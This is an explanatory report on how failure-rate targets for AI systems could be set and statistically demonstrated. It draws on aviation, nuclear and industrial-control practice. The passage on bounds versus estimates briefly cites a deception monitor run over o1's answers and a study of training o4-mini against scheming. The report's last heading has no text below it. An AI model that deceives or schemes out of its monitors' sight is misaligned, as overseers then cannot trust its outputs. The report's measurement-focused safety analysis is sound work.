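# Reliability targets for AI systems and the statistics of demonstrating them

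## Failure rates, confidence bounds and the questions in dispute

A reliability target is the highest rate at which a system may fail in a given use. Aviation and nuclear power have worked with such targets for decades. People still disagree about whether to set them for AI systems, at what level, and how to tell whether a system meets one. Much of the disagreement is about what a test can show. Suppose a language model answers a thousand test questions without a failure and then receives a billion questions from its users. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test rules out only failure rates above about three in a thousand, so the model could still fail about three million times in use. A model that fails once in a million answers would pass the same test 999 times out of a thousand, and would then fail about a thousand times in use.

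Those proportions are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

### Terms

A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement, under a stated rule for judging it. A *trial* is one occasion on which the system can fail: a query, a task, an hour of operation. The *failure rate*, written p below, is the long-run share of trials that fail. Engineers often give the same number in "nines", counting the nines in the success rate. So 99.9% success is three nines, or one failure in a thousand, and six nines is one in a million. (Nines also describe availability, the share of time for which a service is running. That is a different quantity, since a service can run without interruption and give wrong answers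 all day.)

A failure rate belongs to a system in a particular use. The *operational profile* is the set of probabilities with which different inputs and contexts occur in that use, and if the profile changes, p generally changes too. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the familiar example of an operating system that is far more reliable at one site than at another. A *red team* is a group of people or programs that choose inputs to make the system fail, often in light of earlier attempts, so its inputs do not follow the operational profile. The share of its attempts that succeed is also a rate, but the calculations below cannot convert it into a failure rate for ordinary use.

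In conventional software, Littlewood explains, a program that fails on an input will fail on it again whenever the same circumstances recur, so the uncertainty is about when that input will next arrive. Language models add a second source of uncertainty because they usually sample their answers, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all queries, weighted by how often each query occurs in real use.

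Some systems act only on demand, and others run continuously. Littlewood's example of an on-demand system is the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which was required to fail at most once in a thousand demands. For aircraft flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, model separate demands as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. They model continuous operation as a Poisson process, in which failures arrive at a constant average rate per hour. When demands are frequent and failures are rare, the two models give nearly the same results, and multiplying the chance of failure per demand by the number of demands per hour gives the hourly failure rate. A system that fails once in a million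 queries and handles 10,000 queries an hour fails about once every hundred hours.

### The zero-failure bound

If the failure rate is p, one trial passes with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. To get a bound out of a clean run, the tester chooses a small probability α, usually 5%, and finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

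(1 − p)^n = α

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p and slightly below it, so the solution is at most

p ≈ ln(1/α) / n

With α at 5%, the numerator is ln 20, or about 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. With α at 1%, the bound is about 4.6/n. If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the probability of at least one failure in the run would have been more than 1 − α.

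This *zero-failure bound* is an *upper confidence bound*, which the tester calculates from the test results. If the test were repeated many times, the calculated bound would fall below the true failure rate in at most a stated share of repetitions, here 5%. The 95% confidence level therefore describes the method. To claim a 95% chance that this particular model's failure rate is below its bound, the tester also needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test.

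In medicine the 95% version is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The approximation is good from about thirty trials upwards. At n = 30 it gives 10%, and the exact answer is 9.5%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) offered another reading, perhaps easier to remember, that after n patients without an event, three events among another n would still be quite possible.

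The formula also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claim. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 ÷ 0.000001, or 3 million, trials at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the same multiples for hours of operation. The multiples are the same because the chance of no failure in T hours at a rate of λ per hour is e^(−λT), and setting that equal to α gives λ = ln(1/α)/T.

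A test that produces failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. With one failure, the tester solves for the rate at which a result of one failure or none would have a 5% probability. If m stands for np, the expected number of failures, the equation is e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, and m is 4.74. With two failures, the equation is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, and m is 6.30. The upper bounds are 4.74/n and 6.30/n. These approximate the exact binomial calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses as a way to bound the rate of harmful output. The interval also has a lower bound, which is zero when the sample contains no failures.

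| Claim: failure rate below | Trials, no failures (95%) | Trials, one failure (95%) | Trials, two failures (95%) | Trials, no failures (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 6.30 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 6.30 billion | 4.6 billion |

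The table understates the difficulty for the system's developer. A model whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials. To have a 95% chance of passing with no failures, its true rate must be about 58 times lower than the target. A plan that allows up to two failures in 6.3 million trials requires about twice as much testing but reduces that factor to roughly 8.

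The tester also has to set the plan before testing begins. A tester who plans to run 3 million trials, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4.74 million has given the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass about 7.6% of the time, rather than the 5% implied by the stated confidence level.

### Bounds and estimates

An upper bound is a ceiling on the failure rate, while an estimate is a best guess at the rate itself and requires observed failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) collects examples of both from the testing of recent models. OpenAI ran a deception monitor over the answers its 2024 model o1 gave to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and reported that the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. That is about 170 answers, enough to estimate the flag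 rate to within roughly 8% of its value either way. A study of training against scheming found no instance of one particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The zero-failure bound is about 0.11%, but the true rate could be anywhere from that level to a thousand times lower or less.

The number of trials needed to estimate a failure rate precisely depends on how much the count of failures varies. A test of n trials with failure rate p produces np failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative standard error is about 1/√(np). For a relative standard error of 10%, np must be 100, so n must be about 100/p. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is 100 million trials, about thirty times as many as the zero-failure bound requires. Both numbers of trials are inversely proportional to the failure rate, so each extra nine of reliability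 requires ten times as many trials.

Comparisons between systems suffer in particular. Reichherzer and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and fine-tuned it to write code that compares two secret tokens in constant time. The failure was a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs of each model, before and after the fine-tuning, typically returned no failures at all. "Zero is not a rate", they remark, and with a ceiling of about 0.15% on both models nobody could tell whether the training had made the failure rarer. By direct counting it took a few hundred thousand runs in total to establish that it had. (Several groups have proposed methods that need far fewer trials.)

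*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when an analyst uses confidence bounds as estimates and combines several of them, the pessimism compounds. If two independent components each have failure rates exactly at their 95% bounds, the chance that both would have passed their tests without a failure is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. A calculation that uses both bounds therefore describes a much less likely situation than its "95%" label suggests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback similarly argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that bounds chosen out of caution may lead to worse predictions and decisions later. They would rather the analyst put everything already known into the prior and carry the whole range of uncertainty forward. How well this works for an AI system depends on the prior, and two analysts with different opinions of a new model can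 draw different conclusions from the same failure-free test.

### Three assumptions

The bound follows from the arithmetic only if the trials are independent, the test inputs arrive with the same probabilities as in real use, and somebody judges every result correctly.

Independence means that once p is known, the outcome of one trial carries no information about the next. The model also assumes that p stays the same throughout. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a part of the Linux kernel's working memory that is deliberately left uncleared at start-up because the random-number generator takes its seed from there. Something from the previous run therefore survives into the next, so the runs are not strictly separate trials. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks raises the same problem. Even without memory, a model's generations are not always independent, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower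 Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) cautions. The effect can be large. If 3 million test questions consist of 30,000 groups of a hundred rephrasings, and each group passes or fails as a block, the test has only 30,000 independent trials and supports a bound of one in ten thousand. Sampling a single query 3 million times would provide a lot of information about that query's elicitation probability but almost none about other queries.

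Because of the requirement on inputs, Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, reserve the name "statistical testing" for tests that select cases at random with the probabilities of actual use. Tests of extreme or tricky cases may be good at finding faults, but they do not measure p. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software no longer does its critical job. The maintainer's records of past operation do not include that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software fails there, and no amount of failure-free history would have given warning. Suppose one in 100,000 real queries is of a kind that always causes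 a failure and never appears in the test. The true failure rate is then at least ten in a million, even if 3 million clean trials seemed to establish a lower one.

The *grader* is the person or program that decides whether an output is a failure (older writing on software says "oracle"). Ladkin and Littlewood require it to miss no failures and raise no false alarms. A grader that misses half of all failures, at random, doubles the bound, so a claim of one in a million needs 6 million trials with nothing flagged, instead of 3 million. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 will produce about 300 flags in 3 million trials, and someone has to check whether any of them are real failures.

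### Five views

People who accept this arithmetic still draw different conclusions from it. Some hold that AI systems should meet numerical targets, as other hazardous technologies do; *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that safety-critical fields all set target probabilities for catastrophic failures. Others would judge AI systems against the error rate of the people who now do the same work. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, is the classic source for the position that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates before a system enters service. Jones and colleagues, like Reichherzer and colleagues, maintain that evaluators can estimate how often rare failures occur from a practical amount of testing if they use more than a count of passes and failures. Some also argue that frequency is the wrong measure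 when someone is searching for failures.

The disagreements between these views are often about facts. They concern what should count as one trial, how closely test inputs resemble real ones, whether a red team's success rate predicts incidents in use, how much reliability improves when developers fix the failures they find, and whether any grader can recognise a one-in-a-million failure when it occurs.

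## Reliability targets in aviation, nuclear power and industrial control

Writers who want numerical targets for AI often cite aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as its first example of a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated risk that a regulator or company will accept. The number comes from a short calculation that British regulators made for Concorde. It applies to each kind of failure separately, and manufacturers rely mostly on analysis to show that they meet it.

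### The one-in-a-billion target

An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large airliners, reconstructs the calculation. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that in a new aircraft such accidents should be rarer than

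10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour

This was a budget for all catastrophic system failures together. To check it, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard in the aircraft and add up the results, which the authority came to regard as impractical. It therefore assumed that an airliner has at most a hundred catastrophic *failure conditions*. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures or errors bring about, such as the loss of all pitch control. Each received an equal share of the budget:

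10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the count of one hundred conditions is an assumption. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would exceed the budget tenfold.

The limit applies to each condition separately, so the combined risk grows with the number of conditions. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A condition at exactly 10^-9 per flight hour would occur 0.09 times on average over the life of the fleet, which fits the FAA's description of such events as not expected to happen to any aircraft of the type. A hundred such conditions would together occur nine times on average.

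The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982. It published an amended rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 27 August 2024 and replaced its 1988 guidance three days later, but kept the numbers. The current scale is:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10^-5 |
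| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |

The limits are order-of-magnitude figures. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit in the table, because data on component failures are rarely precise. For minor conditions, it does not ask for a calculation.

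Meeting the numerical target is not enough for the FAA. With very few exceptions, it forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, however improbable the failure is. It also rejects a calculated probability of 10^-9 per hour if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and it says the values are not goals for the accident rate. The FAA excludes sabotage and other intentional acts from the outside events that an analysis must consider, so the target applies only to accidents.

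### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators usually measure a reactor's safety by its *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year in which the fuel overheats enough to be seriously damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 10^-4 per reactor-year. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have recommended the same figure for existing plants and 10^-5 for new ones. If 400 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 10^-4, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average.

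Koessler and colleagues report that the UK treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 10^-4 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10^-6. Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These limits can't be compared with core damage frequencies, because a reactor's core can be damaged without killing anyone outside the plant.

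A plant's operating record is too short to show compliance, since even sixty years without core damage support an upper bound of only one in twenty a year. Engineers instead use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates the frequency of core damage from events that are common enough to count. They list the initiating events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often each occurs. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator either responds correctly or does not. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probability of each branch along a path gives the frequency of that sequence, and adding up all the paths that end in core damage gives the total.

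With invented numbers, suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators fail to start on one such occasion in a thousand, and in one of ten of those cases nobody restores power in time. The sequence contributes

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10^-6 core damage events a year

Plant records can support the first factor, and repeated start-up tests can support the second. But the analysis depends on a reasonably complete list of initiating events. It also includes probabilities of operator error, which the FAA considers infeasible to quantify for flight crews.

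### Industrial control

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It applies to *safety functions*, for example opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. Engineers give each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each level has a band of permitted failure rates. There are two scales, one for functions that act at most about once a year and one for functions that act often or continuously. In the 2010 edition they are:

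| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 but describe roughly the same risk. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10^-8 failures an hour is about 10^-4 a year. A function that has to act once a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 also fails about 10^-4 times a year. Confusing the columns, or the two ends of a band, produces large errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* puts the SIL 4 limit at 10^-5, which is the lower edge of the low-demand band, but a function qualifies for SIL 4 if its probability of failure on demand is below 10^-4.

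Supporting SIL 4 at 95% confidence from operating history alone takes 30,000 demands or 300 million hours without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who claims SIL 3 for an operating system based on about 100 million failure-free hours, three times the required number. They would not accept the claim, because they require identical inputs and see no practical way for the client to meet that requirement.

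### Fault trees and common causes

Directly demonstrating a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is too many to fly with a new airliner. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of parts and calculate the rate for the system with a *fault tree*. The tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the events below must happen to cause the event above, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough.

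Suppose two channels can each move a control surface and the loss of both is catastrophic. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, every flight lasts one hour, and both channels work at take-off. If they fail independently, an AND gate gives

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10 per flight hour

This is ten times better than the limit. The manufacturer needs only 300,000 failure-free hours to support the rate for a channel, which a hundred units could complete in about four months. With redundancy, a practical test seems to support a rate that no test could demonstrate directly.

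The independence of the channels carries the whole argument. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both, such as a lost power supply. These common causes enter the tree through an OR gate. With λ for the failure rate of a channel, the rate for the system is approximately

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)²

| Design | Independent failures | Common cause | Total per flight hour |
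|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, β = 0 | 10^-10 | 0 | 10^-10 |
| Two channels, β = 1% | 10^-10 | 10^-7 | 10^-7 |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable, β = 1% | 10^-12 | 10^-8 | 10^-8 |
| Three channels, β = 1% | 10^-15 | 10^-7 | 10^-7 |

The 1% is an assumption for illustration. Even this small share makes the system fail about a thousand times as often as it would if the channels were independent, and the common cause then accounts for 99.9% of failures. A third channel hardly helps, because a common cause is assumed to disable all three. To meet 10^-9 with the original pair, β would have to be below about one in 11,000. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that would take about 33,000 single-channel failures, with no failure that disabled both channels. The difficulty of demonstrating a very low failure rate therefore becomes one of demonstrating that the channels fail independently.

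Under FAA rules, any set of failures counts as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. The FAA's examples of common causes include leaking fluids, a sensor that supplies several systems, and errors in design or maintenance. Some dependencies are hard to see in a design. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

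Undetected failures cause a similar problem. If channel A in the example fails silently and mechanics check it every 100 hours, its failure rate multiplied by the interval is one in a thousand, the most that the FAA recommends for a hidden failure of this importance. The chance that A has already failed on an average flight is half of that. The chance that A has already failed and B then fails too is 5 × 10^-4 × 10^-5, or 5 × 10^-9, which is five times the limit even before counting common causes.

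### Why software has an assurance level and no failure rate

Electronic parts wear out and break, and a manufacturer can count those failures across thousands of identical parts. A software fault is a design error that is present in every copy from the start. Two channels that run the same program on the same inputs will generally fail together, so for software errors β is close to 1 and a second copy adds almost no reliability.

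Testing cannot remove all such errors from a complex system. The FAA notes that engineers may be unable to identify every state the system can enter, or to run all the tests those states would require. It accepts *development assurance* instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous this work must be.

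The usual standard for software is DO-178, which has levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. At level A, developers must trace the code to its requirements and show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision and that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The requirements are lighter at each lower level. A level does not correspond to a failure rate, so an analyst may not enter 10^-9 in a fault tree on the grounds that a program meets level A.

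This leaves a gap, because a program that can bring down a system by itself must be at least as reliable as the system's target, whether or not anyone has calculated the program's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood make this point about IEC 61508, under which engineers use recommended development methods and need not demonstrate the software's reliability. They believe such demonstrations should be routine, but know of very few that have satisfied assessors. In aviation, the main support for this practice is its record in service, which the FAA cites as its reason for keeping the Concorde numbers. That record comes from conventional software, which people wrote to meet explicit requirements.

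### What AI systems have and lack

A fault tree needs parts with known failure rates, but nobody can measure the failure rates of a neural network's layers separately and combine them into a rate for its answers. Engineers can still treat the whole model as one component, measure its failure rate as far as testing allows, and surround it with conventional limits and backups. The common-cause calculation then applies to the backups. A second copy of the same language model is a poor check on the first because both come from the same training and may well make the same mistakes.

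The analysis also starts from a list of functions and the ways each could go wrong. Such a list exists for a flight-control computer but not for a general-purpose assistant. A developer can still write one for a narrow use of an assistant, such as sorting insurance claims.

Perhaps the larger difference is that AI models change more often and less predictably. The FAA lets manufacturers cite an earlier system's service history if they can show that it is similar in design and use, and it requires them to reassess the effect on safety after any modification. AI developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may behave differently in ways they cannot predict from the change. A model's operating record is therefore weaker evidence about its successor than a hydraulic pump's record is about the next batch of pumps.

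AI systems accumulate exposure quickly. A popular model can receive more queries in a day than the total hours an airliner type flies in its lifetime, and developers can run exact copies that do not wear out. But developers mostly lack a complete count of failures because a wrong answer, unlike an airliner crash, may go unnoticed.

Newer models are not clearly closer to meeting these targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that, across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy on two benchmarks improved much more than a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability. That score runs from 0 to 1 and does not convert into failures per task, so it cannot place any of these models on the aviation or SIL scales.

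### Proposals for machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published draft specifications for trustworthy AI as NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act that should maintain the current level of safety. The draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

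EASA's approach to learned models is close to development assurance. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) observes that a learned model's behaviour may be hard to describe fully through requirements, which conventional assurance depends on, and that nobody can separate this behaviour from the training data. It therefore asks for robustness tests, monitoring in service, and evidence that the data represent the conditions of use. The paper gives no permitted failure rate for a model.

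The agency told the aviation training press (Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*) that it would at first limit AI to less critical functions and would bar safety-related systems from learning in operation. Developers would train them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process, which would restore some of the stability that service records need.

In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent during the operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, says in the same article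 that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that make decisions alongside a human or subject to human override. He gives 2050 for systems that no human can override.

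## The case for numerical targets derived from volume and severity

The British authority derived aviation's limit by dividing a tolerable accident rate among the ways an aircraft could fail. A developer can set a target for an AI system similarly, by dividing a tolerable amount of harm by the number of times the system could cause it.

The main reason to set numerical targets is that even rare failures are bound to occur in a widely used system, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes. A developer who releases such a system without naming an acceptable failure rate has still accepted some rate, but outsiders can't dispute it and the company's own staff can't test whether the system meets it.

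### The formula

Let N be the number of trials in a period, p the failure rate, and h the chance that a failure causes the harm in question. The system then fails Np times on average and causes Nph harms. If T is the number of harms that people will tolerate in the period, the highest acceptable failure rate is

p = T / (N × h)

Take an assistant that gives a billion responses a day. The failure is telling someone with symptoms of a medical emergency that they can safely wait, and the harm is death or permanent injury. Suppose the limit is one such harm a month, and one failure in a thousand leads to it. A month has 30 billion responses, so

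p = 1 / (3 × 10^10 × 10^-3) ≈ 3.3 × 10^-8

That is one failure in 30 million responses, or about a thousand failures a month, one of which does serious harm. The zero-failure bound requires 90 million trials without a failure to support the claim. The assistant produces that many responses in about two hours, but someone has to judge each one.

N can be measured, and so can h with effort, but T is a decision about how much harm to accept. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries set such limits by looking at risks people already take, such as driving, by copying another industry's limit, or by weighing costs against benefits. Where the harm also happens without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase, in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than 5% more from shark attacks. In the example, T would then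 cover only the people who would have been better off without the assistant.

The value of h depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 generations per model on 90 prompts and defines failure in three ways. The narrowest definition covers only harmful answers, a wider one adds answers that should have been refusals, and the widest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, so how the two compare depends on the definition. Gibberish rarely hurts anyone, so a developer who counts it as a failure should give it a much smaller h.

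### Restricting the target to the relevant situation

Most of the 30 billion responses have nothing to do with medical emergencies. If one response in 10,000 answers a person who describes emergency symptoms, the assistant meets the situation 3 million times a month. The target within it is

p = 1 / (3 × 10^6 × 10^-3) ≈ 3.3 × 10^-4

A tester can support this with about 9,000 clean trials instead of 90 million. The permitted harm is the same, but the tester no longer runs 9,999 of every 10,000 trials on conversations where this failure cannot occur.

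The saving depends on several conditions:

- Failures outside the situation must not cause the same harm. At the same h, a rate of one in 30 million elsewhere would use up the whole monthly limit, and the 9,000 trials would not reveal it. The developer has to rule this out by the definition of the failure or by a separate argument.
- The share must be right. If the situation really accounts for one response in 1,000, the target falls to 3.3 × 10^-5 and the test needs 90,000 trials. A count that misses people who describe chest pain in slang, or in a language the developer did not search, will be too low.
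- The trials must follow the operational profile within the situation, including its mix of languages, symptoms and conversation lengths.
- The value of h must come from failures in that situation.

If several situations can lead to serious harm, a developer also has to divide the limit among them. Suppose twenty situations, each as common and as dangerous as this one, are together allowed to cause one harm a month. If each gets a twentieth of the limit, each needs 180,000 clean trials, or 3.6 million in all. With a single limit for the group, 180,000 trials are enough in total, provided the sample mixes the situations in their real proportions. According to Koessler and colleagues, US launch regulators similarly replaced separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total.

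### How far the answer moves with h

Developers rarely know what happens to a user after a bad answer, but they can estimate h by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each step given the ones before it. To use invented numbers for the emergency advice, if half of users believe the answer, a fifth of those would otherwise have sought help, a tenth of those are in danger, and a tenth of those suffer lasting harm from the delay, then h is the product of these fractions, or one in a thousand.

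If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine either way. A hundredfold range for h is therefore realistic:

| Chance that a failure causes the harm | Target per response | Target within the situation | Clean trials within the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 × 10^-9 | 3.3 × 10^-5 | 90,000 |
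| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 × 10^-8 | 3.3 × 10^-4 | 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 × 10^-7 | 3.3 × 10^-3 | 900 |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of product for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage of the attack. AI can raise all three factors at once, so a developer cannot treat the number of attempts as fixed. Another multiplier depends on how the developer releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access as less, and downloadable weights possibly as more, because people can copy them and remove the safeguards.

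### Catastrophic harm

A limit of one harm a month is an average. If harms arrive independently, 37% of months will have none and 8% will have three or more, and within a year or two an operator can see whether the average is roughly right. Nobody can wait for an average when a single event might kill a thousand people. The usual quantity is then the probability of at least one event in a year:

P = 1 − e^(−Nph) ≈ Nph when Nph is small

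N is now the number of trials in a year, and the annual limit on P replaces T. Suppose the limit for an event with 1,000 deaths is one in a million per year, and one failure in a million leads to such an event. At a billion responses a day, the target is about 2.7 × 10^-12 per response. Demonstrating it takes about 1.1 trillion trials without a failure, or three years of the assistant's entire traffic. If only one response in a million concerns the dangerous subject, testing only those responses reduces this to 1.1 million trials. But this restriction is less trustworthy here, because people who want help with an attack may disguise their requests.

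Expected deaths alone do not describe what most regulators care about. One death a year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same average, yet many regulators set separate limits for the death of an individual and for the death of a group in a single event. For groups they often draw a frequency-severity curve, also called an F/N curve, which gives the highest permitted frequency F of events that kill at least D people. A common form is

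F(D) ≤ C / D^a

where C is the permitted frequency of events with at least one death. With a = 1, an event that is ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With a = 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. If C is one in a thousand years, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 10^-6 a year in the first case and 10^-9 in the second.

Acceptable limits differ at least that much between industries. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable frequency of an event killing 1,000 people ranged from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year. The looser limit comes from British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the stricter one from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. A developer who borrows a limit from another industry can therefore choose among values that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

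All copies of a model also share its faults. Suppose a developer releases a new version each month, and one version in a thousand has a flaw that causes a million failures before the developer withdraws that version. The average is still a thousand failures a month, so the assistant meets the target of 3.3 × 10^-8. But with h at one in a thousand, 999 months in a thousand pass without harm and the other causes about a thousand deaths or permanent injuries. A target for the average failure rate does not prevent this, so the developer also needs a limit on the probability that a release contains such a flaw.

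A concentrated flaw is easier to find before release. The flawed version fails about once in 30,000 responses, so 90,000 representative trials of each new version would have a 95% chance of revealing it. They would not reveal a flaw that depends on something absent from the test, such as a later date or a news event.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, such as being able to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because ability is only one cause of harm. Measuring risk in deaths or dollars also gives different dangers a common unit, so a company can divide its safety spending consistently. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide after a test that the result was acceptable. A risk limit also leaves developers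 free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless give risk thresholds a limited role. Incident data are scarce, a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to trace every consequence, and people disagree about how to value lives or treat uncertainty. A company that needs a low risk estimate to release a model also has an incentive to produce one. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

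The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes risk thresholds in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as a direct measure of risk that is difficult to implement reliably. Both judgements concern rare, large-scale harms. The shortage of data is a weaker objection to numerical targets for bad medical advice, which happens often enough to measure.

Developers have mostly not set targets this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that they usually base decisions on capability thresholds, which show that harm is possible but are weak evidence of how likely it is. Many developers also judge *marginal risk*, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. If the baseline is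 the previous model and each release may add 10% to its risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 even though each one passed. The paper also notes that developers often leave out safety margins and rarely combine separate risks into a total.

### Numbers already in use

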